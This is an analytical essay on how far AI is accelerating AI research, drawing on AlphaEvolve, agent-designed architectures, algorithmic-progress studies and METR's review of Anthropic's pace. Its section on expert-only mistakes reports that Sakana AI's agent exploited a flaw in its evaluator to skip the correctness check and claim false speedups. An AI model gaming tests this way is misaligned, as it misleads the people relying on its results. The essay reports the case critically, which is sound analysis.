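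OpenAI has since applied general-purpose models to more of the process. In *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models* (November 2026), OpenAI reports that its models optimised circuits in Jalapeño, its first custom chip, and produced significant gains in work with the chipmaker AMD. *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* (Ferreira, 2026) reports a 14% gain in PPA, a combined measure of power, performance and area, for AMD's upcoming flagship graphics chip. The article also repeats a claim that a year's worth of chip development took less than five months. OpenAI has an interest in these results because it sells the models and buys AMD's chips.

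If the whole 14% went into speed, it would equal about five weeks of growth in training compute at the fourfold yearly rate Davidson gave in 2023. Faster design could matter more, but a finished design still has to be tested and manufactured. If design takes 12 months and testing and manufacturing take another 18, cutting design to five months would shorten the total from 30 months to 23, making the process only 1.3 times faster.

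### A comparison from software verification

Formal verification, which is largely separate from AI development, is a good example of a scarce skill becoming plentiful. It means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property, in a form that a computer can check. Few programmers know how to do this. Gerwin Klein and colleagues needed about 20 person-years to verify seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found.

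At least some of Claude's proofs cover much less than the seL4 proof, so these numbers do not mean that Claude did the equivalent of 123 seL4 projects. Klein's team proved that seL4's code always behaves as its detailed specification requires. Claude's proofs for one library for RISC-V chips show that single-threaded test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The 20 person-years for seL4 also included about nine on general tools and methods, and the team estimated that proving a similar system correct would take only six.

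Even so, people would probably never have written such proofs for most of these libraries, so Claude did more than save time on planned work. Verification suits AI well because a computer can check that a proof is valid without an expert reading it. Someone still has to decide whether the proof covers the right property, and a valid proof of an unimportant property could give users false confidence.

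### What experts know but have not written down

Much expert knowledge is tacit, meaning that people can use it but can't fully put it into words. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. None of them succeeded from written instructions alone, and they all needed contact with people who had already built one. An AI company has similar unwritten knowledge, such as which warnings its engineers can safely ignore and which small irregularities have ruined past training runs.

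Agents can sometimes make up for missing knowledge by experimenting. Claude traced Anthropic's crashing jobs to an obscure setting by testing one setting at a time, so it did not need to know the answer beforehand. This works when tests are quick and cheap, but not for knowledge that people gained from a few very large training runs, because nobody would let an agent repeat those runs to learn it.

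Relying on AI could also reduce the supply of human experts. One Anthropic employee described each request that goes to Claude instead of a colleague as "a lost bid for human collaboration". Junior staff also learn things that nobody has written down by asking colleagues for help. A company that ended this practice too early might later have too few people who can tell when the AI is wrong.

AI may also handle the easy requests and leave the hard ones. Suppose it handles 12 of the laboratory's 20 weekly requests, but the other eight each take an expert a full week. Those eight made up 80% of the original work. The five experts can finish only five a week, so the backlog still grows by three a week.

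### Mistakes that only an expert would notice

People who ask AI for specialist work often can't judge the result. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced an agent that it said could make common operations 10 to 100 times faster by writing better kernels. Outside programmers soon found that one of its supposedly faster kernels was slower than the original. The agent had exploited a flaw in the testing program that let it avoid the correctness check in some cases. Sakana's staff had missed the exploit, and the company acknowledged the problem.

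Some errors could do damage long before anyone found them. A kernel might be slightly inaccurate on rare inputs, pass its tests, and spoil a training run weeks later. Suppose a set of 20 new kernels would cut a 90-day run by nine days, but a hidden error in any of them would delay the run by 30 days. If each kernel has a 2% chance of containing such an error, there is a 33% chance that at least one does, and the expected delay is about ten days. Using the kernels would then lose slightly more time than it saved, on average. If the chance were 0.5% for each kernel, the expected delay would be about three days, and using them would save about six days on average.

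An expert could reduce the risk by comparing each kernel's output with that of slower, trusted code on carefully chosen inputs. This takes less time than writing the kernels, so a few experts could support many more projects. But the laboratory would still need those experts, and projects could end up waiting for them to check kernels.

### When ending bottlenecks compounds

Removing a bottleneck speeds up research once. Suppose a laboratory has experts who can support 10 projects a week, a team that can add the code for 15 to the training system, reviewers who can handle 20, and chips that can run 25. If AI removes the three human limits in that order, output rises from 10 projects a week to 15, then 20, then 25, gains of 50%, 33%, and 25%. After that, the laboratory can speed up only by getting more chips or using less compute per project.

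The gains could compound if removing one bottleneck helped the company build AI that could remove the next one sooner. Suppose each removal makes AI progress 15% faster, and the first takes six months. After 17 removals, progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start. Each removal would come sooner than the last, so all 17 would take about three and a half years, instead of eight and a half at six months each. But if the first gain were 15% and each later gain were half the size of the one before, progress would never be more than about a third faster than at the start.

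Shrinking gains seem more likely if companies deal with the worst bottlenecks first. OpenAI also expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the important bottlenecks. But one new model can improve at many skills together. A model that became better at writing kernels, reviewing code and diagnosing failed training runs could remove three bottlenecks at once, and its successor might soon remove several more. This could continue only while the next limit was a skill that AI could learn. Once chips were the limit, more expertise would help only if it got more research out of the same computing power.

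## AI finds better algorithms

The fourth mechanism is AI finding better algorithms. A better algorithm gets more out of the same computing power, so it can help even when the supply of chips limits progress. AI that only works faster, runs more tests or stands in for specialists still needs people to supply most of the ideas.

A discovery can improve the present approach a little, improve it a lot, or replace it. Most improvements are small, such as a better learning-rate schedule that saves a few per cent of the training compute. A much larger one is Muon, an optimizer that people designed in 2024. An optimizer is the rule for changing the network's numbers at each training step. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) cites an estimate that training with Muon is up to twice as efficient as training with AdamW, the usual choice before it. A replacement would be a different kind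 of system, such as one that learned from experience as efficiently as a human brain.

### How improvements add up

Algorithmic efficiency gains compound, so ten gains of 10% each make training about 2.6 times more efficient, and about 24 make it ten times more efficient.

Gains from different algorithmic improvements often overlap in practice, because two changes may fix the same weakness. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) combined several changes that should have multiplied to a 21.7-fold gain, but measured only 7.9-fold, a loss of one third on a logarithmic scale. With the same proportional loss, ten gains of 10% would multiply to 1.9-fold instead of 2.6-fold, and a tenfold gain would take about 36 of them.

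The speedup from small gains therefore depends heavily on how often AI finds them. One 10% gain a month would make training about 3.1 times more efficient in a year if the gains multiplied fully, which is close to the historical pace. One a week would make it about 140 times more efficient, or 28 times after accounting for the overlap between gains. Small gains could be enough for a fast takeoff, but only if agents kept finding them several times as often as people have. A single tenfold gain would not depend on frequent, continued discoveries, and the company could build its next training run around it.

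### Where past gains came from

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate of how fast algorithms have improved. The paper fitted a formula to test results from more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023, predicting a model's performance from its size, training data and year. It credited better algorithms with any improvement that size and data could not explain. It found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of five to 14 months. This is an efficiency gain of about 2.8-fold a year, or roughly 22,000-fold over the whole period.

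Their formula assumes a steady rate of progress, so it doesn't show whether progress came from thousands of small steps or a few large ones. To find the steps, Gundlach and colleagues replaced the components of a small modern transformer with older ones, one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed. Most of the newer components had each cut compute by less than half, and all the changes they tested gave less than a tenfold gain combined.

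They then compared transformers of several sizes with the LSTM, an earlier design that reads text in order and carries a running summary forward. To reach a fairly low standard, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. To reach a higher one, it needed 29 times as much. The transformer's advantage grows with scale, so Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to the training budgets of 2023. By this method they could account for a total gain of about 3,360-fold:

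| Source of the gain | Gain at 2023 budgets | Share of the total (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the LSTM with the transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All the other changes they included | 2.6 times | 12% |

The second row refers to a correction from 2022, when DeepMind researchers showed that companies had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. This mistake also wasted more compute at larger scales.

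The 72% depends on a long extrapolation from experiments whose largest model had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and a small error in the LSTM's curve would change the multiplier a lot. The comparison also uses a plain LSTM, but researchers had been adding attention, the transformer's central operation, to such networks since 2014, so the step the field took in 2017 was smaller than the table suggests. Gundlach and colleagues did not test better training data themselves, and their study stops before companies began to rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

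If algorithmic progress came from steadily accumulating small steps, AI would speed it up roughly in proportion to how many more steps it could find. Agents that run thousands of low-compute tests would be well suited to finding such steps, but not to finding a few changes that help only at large scale. At the smallest scales in the study, all the algorithmic progress since 2012 amounts to only about a 20-fold gain.

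Some of what looks like algorithmic progress in the historical record comes from growth in compute, and it would stop if the stock of chips were fixed. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with the mixture-of-experts transformer, a design that uses only part of its network for each word. They calculate that, even without any later inventions, its advantage over the older LSTM design would have grown by about 63% a year because companies kept building bigger models. Its advantage over an ordinary transformer would have stayed at about twofold.

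But a rare discovery would be worth far more. A 352-fold gain equals five to six years of algorithmic progress at the pace Ho and colleagues measured. If AI could make discoveries like the transformer more often than people do, this mechanism could be the strongest of the four.

### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, searches for better algorithms by a kind of artificial evolution. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the procedure:

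1. A person writes instructions for the task, supplies a working program to start from, and writes an evaluator, which is a separate program that scores each attempt.
2. The system picks programs from its database of earlier attempts and puts them into a prompt.
3. A language model reads the prompt and proposes changes to the code.
4. The system runs each new program and the evaluator scores it.
5. The best correct programs go into the database, along with enough variety to keep the search from settling on one idea too early. The system then returns to step 2.

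Evolution in nature relies on random mutations, most of which are useless. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that a language model makes better mutations to programs because it can read earlier programs and follow an expert's advice.

The most famous result concerns multiplying two grids of numbers with four rows and four columns each. The ordinary method takes 64 multiplications, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and also works for complex numbers. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that in tests on 54 grid sizes, AlphaEvolve matched the best known method for 38 and beat it for 14.

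Saving one multiplication in 49 reduces the total by about 2%. Applying the method repeatedly to a grid with 4,096 rows and columns would save about 12% of the multiplications compared with Strassen's method. But AI chips normally use the ordinary method, because their circuits are built for it and the methods with fewer multiplications require extra additions and more movement of data. Mathematicians have long known methods that need far fewer multiplications in theory, but these are faster only on grids too large for any real computer.

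The useful savings came from more routine problems. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system found a simple rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. The system also made one of the kernels used in training Gemini 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. These two figures imply that the kernel took up only about 5% of the training time.

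AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so this was a small case of AI speeding up the training of its own successor. But at 1% each, making training ten times faster would take more than 230 such improvements. The time saved for engineers may matter more. Optimising a kernel used to take experts weeks, and with AlphaEvolve it takes days of automated experiments. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing the company's AI chips. It also reported that the payments company Klarna had used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest transformers. A doubling is easier to find in code that has been optimised less than Gemini's.

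AlphaEvolve needs an automatic score because it produces far more programs than people could judge, and because evolution only works if better programs reliably score higher. For a kernel, the evaluator can check that the output is right and measure how long the kernel takes to run. A new network design can't be scored as quickly and reliably, so researchers have to rely on small trial runs.

### New designs and training methods

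*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026) provides the best public example of an AI-designed architecture. When a transformer reads a new word, it compares that word with all the earlier ones, which takes a lot of computation in long texts. Linear attention instead keeps a memory of fixed size, which takes less computation but can lose details.

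Liu and colleagues set up 16 agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and gave each a background in a different field, such as adaptive filtering or dynamical systems. In each of 80 rounds, one agent proposed a change to the best existing linear-attention design. Other agents reviewed the proposal and, if it passed, wrote the code. The system trained and scored 63 candidates, each with about 150 million parameters.

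The winning version came in round 68. It adds a second, simpler memory for information that is useful whatever the model is looking for, and updates that memory before the main one. Four agents contributed to it in turn, one of them working from a failed version that predicted text better but was worse at reasoning and finding facts. Without the agents' different backgrounds, the search stopped improving after round 22.

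The researchers then trained a 1.3-billion-parameter version of the winning design on about 87 billion tokens. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word, fell from 16.05 to 15.74. Its average score on common-sense questions rose from 52.7% to 54.5%. On artificial tests of finding a fact in a long text, the gain was four percentage points in the small model but less than half a point in the larger one.

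The design kept an advantage when the model became almost nine times larger, while many ideas lose theirs at larger scales. But the larger model, with 1.3 billion parameters, was still slightly smaller than GPT-2 was in 2019. The design was also compared only with other linear-attention designs, and people had chosen the problem, the starting design and the scoring.

Other discoveries come from even smaller tests. In *Auto-Research Arena*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave agents a small language model and nine goals, such as using less memory or training in less time. Each trial lasted at most ten minutes on one chip. Some gains were large. For example, agents cut the number of parameters from 50 million to 13 million while keeping quality above a fixed minimum, set slightly below the original model's quality.

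When Chen and colleagues let an agent combine the discoveries in a model of the original size and train it for an hour, the gain was much smaller. The model's error on new text, measured in bits per byte, fell by about 2%. Many of the discoveries also resembled published ideas, which are impressive for an agent to reinvent but give a frontier company nothing new.

Agents have also improved optimizers. In *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), an agent modified Muon, and the new version beat both the original and AdamW on a model with 124 million parameters. The paper warns that tests on one architecture and one dataset are limited evidence. *OPTScientist* (2026) reports another AI-discovered optimizer that beat Muon on the paper's own benchmark.

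Gains found on small models often fail to carry over to larger ones. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) gives the example of Lion, an optimizer that Google researchers found by automated search in 2023. The paper explains that success at full scale depends on how closely the small tasks resemble the real one. The gain can also disappear if researchers choose the wrong settings for the larger model. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an agent tested about 100 ideas for image recognition. Its final design did well on small benchmarks but fell short of the best existing designs on ImageNet, a much larger benchmark.

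One way around the problem is to make the discovery during the large run itself. In *Reactive Optimizers* (Bai, Liang and colleagues, 2026), an agent monitors a model's training and rewrites the optimizer's code during the run, for example when the error suddenly jumps. On tasks for which nobody had tuned a method, this matched or beat the best standard recipe. Frontier companies do tune their methods for their largest runs, so they would probably gain less. Letting an agent change the code of such an expensive run would also be risky.

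All these agents had a number to improve, and agents do much worse when they have to find a new idea themselves. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one that people had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. None of the models had seen the paper describing that technique. With thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, the best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement.

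*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* supports the same conclusion. It gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars of compute. The agents completed all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. They responded unimaginatively to design flaws and were bad at backing out of dead ends. Three research problems are too few to establish a general rule, and agents have been improving quickly. But as of autumn 2026, there is good evidence that AI finds small gains and very little evidence that it finds large gains in how models learn.

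The present approach may still have a lot of room for improvement. The coding company Magic reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that its training method matches DeepSeek's V4 Pro base model with about a fiftieth of the compute. Magic attributes this to gains that compounded over time, and doesn't credit AI with finding them. The figures are the company's own, and Magic may have partly rediscovered what its competitors already knew, since the largest companies keep their most efficient methods secret. Even so, if a small company can achieve a gain of more than tenfold, a large one with thousands of capable agents might do it in much less time.

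### Famous open problems

AI has also made a major advance in theoretical computer science. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve a problem called 3-SAT must, in the worst case, grow exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a long list of simple logical conditions can all be true at once. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the result came with a computer-checked proof and that other researchers found simpler proofs within days. Anthropic posted its own refutation and said that an internal Claude model had found the central algorithm with no human input.

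In November, OpenAI released an AI-written solution to another famous problem, this one in linear programming, which means finding the best plan under a set of limits, such as the cheapest way to supply shops from several warehouses. Computer scientists have had an algorithm that is efficient in theory since 1979, but its number of steps depends on how many digits the input numbers have. They had looked for decades for a strongly polynomial algorithm, which removes that dependence. The researcher Sophie Huiberts calls this one of the two big open problems in optimisation, and OpenAI's AI solved both.

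These results are strong evidence against the view that AI can only recombine known tricks, because many capable people had looked for such algorithms and failed to find them. But neither result necessarily makes it cheaper to train a language model.

One reason is that the theory concerns how running time grows in the worst case as problems become very large. For example, an algorithm that took 2^(n/log₂ n) steps would have refuted the hypothesis, but with 1,000 variables it would still need about 2^100 steps, which no computer could finish. Meanwhile, existing software already solves many real problems quickly. Ho and colleagues cite a review which found that better algorithms made linear programming software more than 1,000 times faster between 1988 and 1995, without a strongly polynomial method. They also cite an experiment in which modern programs for logical problems, running on computers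 from 1999, solved about as many problems as old programs did on computers from 2019.

Training also doesn't depend on solving either problem. It consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers and adjusting the network a little after each batch of data. A much faster way to solve 3-SAT would help with designing and checking chips, but training would still require the same multiplications.

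A computer can check a proof using very little compute, but testing a new architecture requires experiments. An AI that is excellent at proofs could still lack the chips to run those experiments.

The mathematical results suggest that a lack of ingenuity may not hold AI back for long. If AI's mathematical ability carried over to explaining why networks learn, it might be able to predict which designs would work and skip many experiments. Nobody has yet shown AI doing this on a large scale.

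### How often technologies jump

The research group AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in 38 historical trends, such as the height of buildings and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. It found ten events in which a single step clearly delivered more than a century of progress at the previous rate. The atomic bomb was the most extreme. The energy that explosives release per kilogram had doubled less than twice in 1,100 years, and the bomb doubled it more than 11 times at once.

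Large jumps therefore happen, but they are uncommon. AI Impacts chose many of the trends because someone had suggested they contained a jump, so a random sample would probably contain fewer jumps. A jump in one measure also may not appear in others. For example, early atomic bombs were so expensive that the energy released per dollar showed no clear jump.

Algorithms vary even more in how much they improve. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021), Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson traced the history of more than 100 families of algorithms, each made up of the methods for solving one problem. About half had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved enough to transform how people could use them. For problems with a million items, 30% to 43% of the families had improved faster than computer hardware.

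The size of the problem matters for the same reason it did for the transformer. Suppose an old sorting method takes n² steps and a new one takes n × log₂ n. For 1,000 items, the new method is about 100 times faster. For a million items, it is about 50,000 times faster. The same invention therefore helps users with a lot of data much more than users with little.

These base rates make it unwise to rule out a breakthrough in AI or to expect one in any particular year. They are based on discoveries made by people, and breakthroughs could become more frequent if AI greatly increased research effort.

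### The dispute over a sudden breakthrough

Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain learns and what that means for AI safety, thinks a sudden breakthrough is likely. The human brain is proof that far more efficient learning is possible. Byrnes believes the brain's central learning method is fairly simple, and that someone will eventually find a similar one.

Byrnes expects the new approach to look unimpressive until it is nearly complete. Language models became useful early because they could imitate human writing. A system that had to work things out for itself couldn't rely on imitation, so most of the research would come before it could do anything that language models can't. He guesses that getting from that point to a system that far surpasses people might take between zero and 30 person-years of research. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, whose forecast implies millions. The system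 could run in the data centres that companies had already built for language models.

Byrnes uses DeepMind's AlphaZero as his model for what might follow. In 2017 it learned chess and Go by playing against itself, and passed the best existing programs within days. Byrnes accepts that very profitable technologies seldom advance in sudden leaps that someone could have made years earlier, but he cites wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin as exceptions.

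Ryan Greenblatt replies that weaker versions of the new approach would come first. These would probably waste a lot of compute, and companies would combine them with language models to get some benefit straight away. He expects someone to train a system that automates much of AI research, using a large data centre, more than a year before anyone could train a superhuman system on a home computer. He also notes that a simple idea can take a long time to get right. A 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, but working out its contents took years of research.

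Greenblatt also reads the history of Go differently. Before AlphaZero, programs took many years to get from amateur level to champion level. He estimates that going from a skilled player to one far better than any human would take 30 to 300 times as much compute. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, as in Davidson's 2023 figures, that increase would take about 1.5 to 2.5 years.

Another reply is that evolution built the brain through small changes, each of which had to be useful at the time. The brain's method is therefore probably a collection of improvements, perhaps 20, that each make a system somewhat smarter. Researchers who had found only a few would have a limited or very expensive version of it, and finding the rest would take many more experiments.

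One weakness of this reply is that evolution had to build the brain in an order that made each step useful, but researchers might find the parts in a different order. Someone who copied a steam engine piece by piece might have nothing that worked until the last piece was in place. One of the 20 improvements could also be worth more than all the others, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer. Byrnes would add that a partial version might well be smarter than the one before it but still worse than existing language models, so hardly anyone would notice.

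The transformer fits the gradual view better than its 352-fold multiplier suggests. Researchers had used attention for three years before 2017, and much of the transformer's advantage appeared only as companies built larger models. This history is a reason to expect warning signs before most breakthroughs, but it is weaker evidence about the kind of approach Byrnes imagines, which draws little on language models.

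Agents could also narrow the practical difference between the two views. Suppose a new approach needs 20 improvements in sequence, and people take two months to find and test each one. The series would take more than three years. If AI cut each step to a week, it would take about five months. Every intermediate version would still exist, as Greenblatt expects, but people outside the company might see only the first and last. This requires each test to fit into a week, which is realistic for small models but not for near-frontier training runs.

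### What a breakthrough would set off

The consequences depend on whether the breakthrough reduces the compute needed to train models, to run them, or both. If training becomes ten times more efficient, a company can use the same chips to train a much more capable model, but it can't necessarily run more AI workers unless the new models also need less compute to run. For example, if they do the same work with a tenth of the parameters, the chips that ran 20,000 agents could run 200,000.

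If these agents could do all of the research and had enough compute for experiments, progress would be about 3.2 times as fast, with λ at 0.5 as before. If the breakthrough had taken three years to find, a second one of the same size that took the same effort would arrive in just over 11 months, and the one after that would come sooner still. If the second took ten times as much effort, it would take more than nine years, and the first breakthrough would have been a single jump. The value of r measures the same difference when progress comes in many small steps rather than a few large ones.

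Chan and colleagues expect that under full automation, the AI research workforce would grow 100-fold within months or years, even at the current pace of efficiency improvements. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. A breakthrough that sharply cut running costs would bring much of this growth at once.

A new approach might also make ideas easier to find for a while, because nobody would have made the obvious improvements yet. The transformer's history supports this only mildly. The later design changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested improved training efficiency less than tenfold in total, although better data and reinforcement learning, which they did not test, have added a lot more.

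Extra AI workers would help less if people still did most of the research, or if near-frontier experiments were the main constraint. In either case, a breakthrough would be more likely to remain a single jump.

Even a single jump could be large enough to count as a fast takeoff. If effective compute were already growing tenfold a year, a tenfold gain would bring one extra year of progress, too little to meet the definition. A 352-fold gain, as large as the transformer's, would bring about two and a half years of progress, and a company could put it to use in the few months it takes to train a new model.

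## What the measured speed-up inside AI companies shows

Most of the evidence so far covers one part of the research process at a time, such as writing code or running experiments. The rate at which a company's models improve tests all four mechanisms together. If AI is greatly speeding up research, a company's models should be improving faster than they used to.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, looked for this speed-up at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equal to about two and a half full-time staff held about 15 interviews with employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data.

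### Twice the earlier pace

METR's main public measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A single benchmark stops being useful once models get nearly everything right, so the index combines many benchmarks into one score. It uses the results to estimate how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is. It can compare early and late models that have no tests in common through other models that share tests with both. The AECI relies heavily on Anthropic's internal tests, so its scores aren't comparable with Epoch AI's.

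Steady progress appears on this index as a straight line, which steepens if progress speeds up. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a reader who redrew METR's chart puts the recent trend at 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year in the earlier period.

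METR's other analyses of the same data gave speed-up factors from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. It would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, and METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later rise look steeper than it was. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case their scores are unreliable and 1.4 is too low.

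It also matters whether the line became steeper or jumped once, when Mythos, a larger family of Claude models, arrived in the middle of the period. A single jump would raise the year's average but give no reason to expect another fast year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a jump at Mythos with no other change in pace. The unreleased models in METR's data do not fit that pattern, but dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits quite well. If that is right, the current pace is about 1.6 times the earlier one, and the rest of the year's gain came from moving to a larger model.

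Revenue is a rough check that does not depend on benchmarks. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Total growth sped up as Anthropic, which had been growing about tenfold a year, came to make up more of the total relative to OpenAI, which had been growing three- to fourfold. The faster total growth therefore doesn't confirm that Anthropic itself had sped up.

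METR warns that the link between AECI scores and broader real-world ability is uncertain. The index covers tasks with clear answers, which are also the easiest for companies to train on. Scores on many of Anthropic's benchmarks are also close to the maximum, so the newest models' positions on the index depend on fewer and fewer hard questions.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have risen to about 1.2 times its earlier level. The pace with AI would then be about 1.7 times the pace without it.

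METR had no decisive evidence for this figure, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. METR thinks other factors probably influenced the first part of the acceleration, in late 2025, but it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Any contribution from AI came mostly from helping people. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although researchers described "signs of life".

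A change in training methods could also explain the break. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), notes that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024. Companies introduced reasoning models that year, using reinforcement learning to train them to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI found that the best score on its own index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. Anthropic's models showed no such break until late 2025, when they also began improving about twice as fast. Nobody credited the first break to AI agents, which were too weak at the time, so nostalgebraist suggests that the second may be the same improvement arriving later.

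If AI assistance were the main cause, we might also expect a second break at OpenAI, whose researchers use agents heavily. The public data show only one break for each company, but they are sparse and leave out the companies' best internal models. METR saw Anthropic's figures on reinforcement learning and on the compute used for each kind of training. METR's conclusion also fits part of nostalgebraist's account, since METR attributes the start of the acceleration partly to other causes and credits AI mainly with the pace since then. But OpenAI's models kept improving at their faster pace long after the 2024 break, so a change in training methods can have lasting effects too.

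Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, takes METR's 80% figure for AI's share of the acceleration as a starting point but argues that much of that share is due to experiment compute. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas worth testing, so the company has good reason to give them more chips. METR's finding about training compute does not rule this out, because experiments are a separate use of chips. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the speed-up, which reduces AI's share of the total acceleration from 80% to 44%.

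Whether a speed-up comes from more labour alone or also from more experiment compute matters for predicting a takeoff on a limited stock of chips, even if AI caused the extra spending on experiments. In this model, five times the labour makes software progress 2.4 times as fast if experiment compute stays the same, and five times as fast if compute also grows fivefold. A company that got its speed-up the second way would need more chips each time it repeated it. Tadepalli infers the extra compute from what a sensible company would do, not from Anthropic's records, so 44% is only an estimate of what may have happened.

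Readers can't settle these disputes because METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. It also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal, and that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

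### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic reached a similar figure three months earlier. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, it estimated that AI had sped up its research substantially but had not yet doubled the pace. It was less certain in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was a factor just below 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one of the private report's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

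The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that a company can reach the threshold in two ways. One is to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic says is not close. The other is to make two years' worth of progress in one, provided that AI is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase and the trend is likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The baseline is the fastest extended progress the company achieved before AI contributed much. The policy distinguishes doubling the pace of progress from doubling researchers' productivity.

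On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had published an assessment that concluded, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold.

It is reasonable to allow a decision based on expectations because benchmark scores measure research that a company finished months ago, so by the time a trend is clear, the acceleration is already well under way. Anthropic admits that it noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. But Zinner notes that the filing leaves out which future models Anthropic means and how much acceleration it expects from them. The decision is evidence that people with access to the private data expect the pace to rise, but it does not give outsiders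 a second measurement.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. A company close to the threshold can fall on either side depending on which baseline and indicator it uses, and the practical difference between 1.9 and 2.1 is small.

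### Working back from progress to researchers

If overall progress has doubled, AI must have sped up researchers by much more than that, because their work is only one of the factors that determine the pace of progress. Cotra estimates the researchers' speed-up in three steps.

The first step converts the speed-up in overall progress into a speed-up in software progress. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, so faster software progress has to account for the whole increase. If software normally supplies two thirds of overall progress, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast to double the overall rate. If it supplies half, it has to improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

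Software progress depends on experiment compute as well as researchers' labour, so doubling the labour alone does not double progress. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so software progress grows with the square root of labour. Under that assumption, AI has to make researchers 4 to 9 times as effective to make software improve 2 to 3 times as fast.

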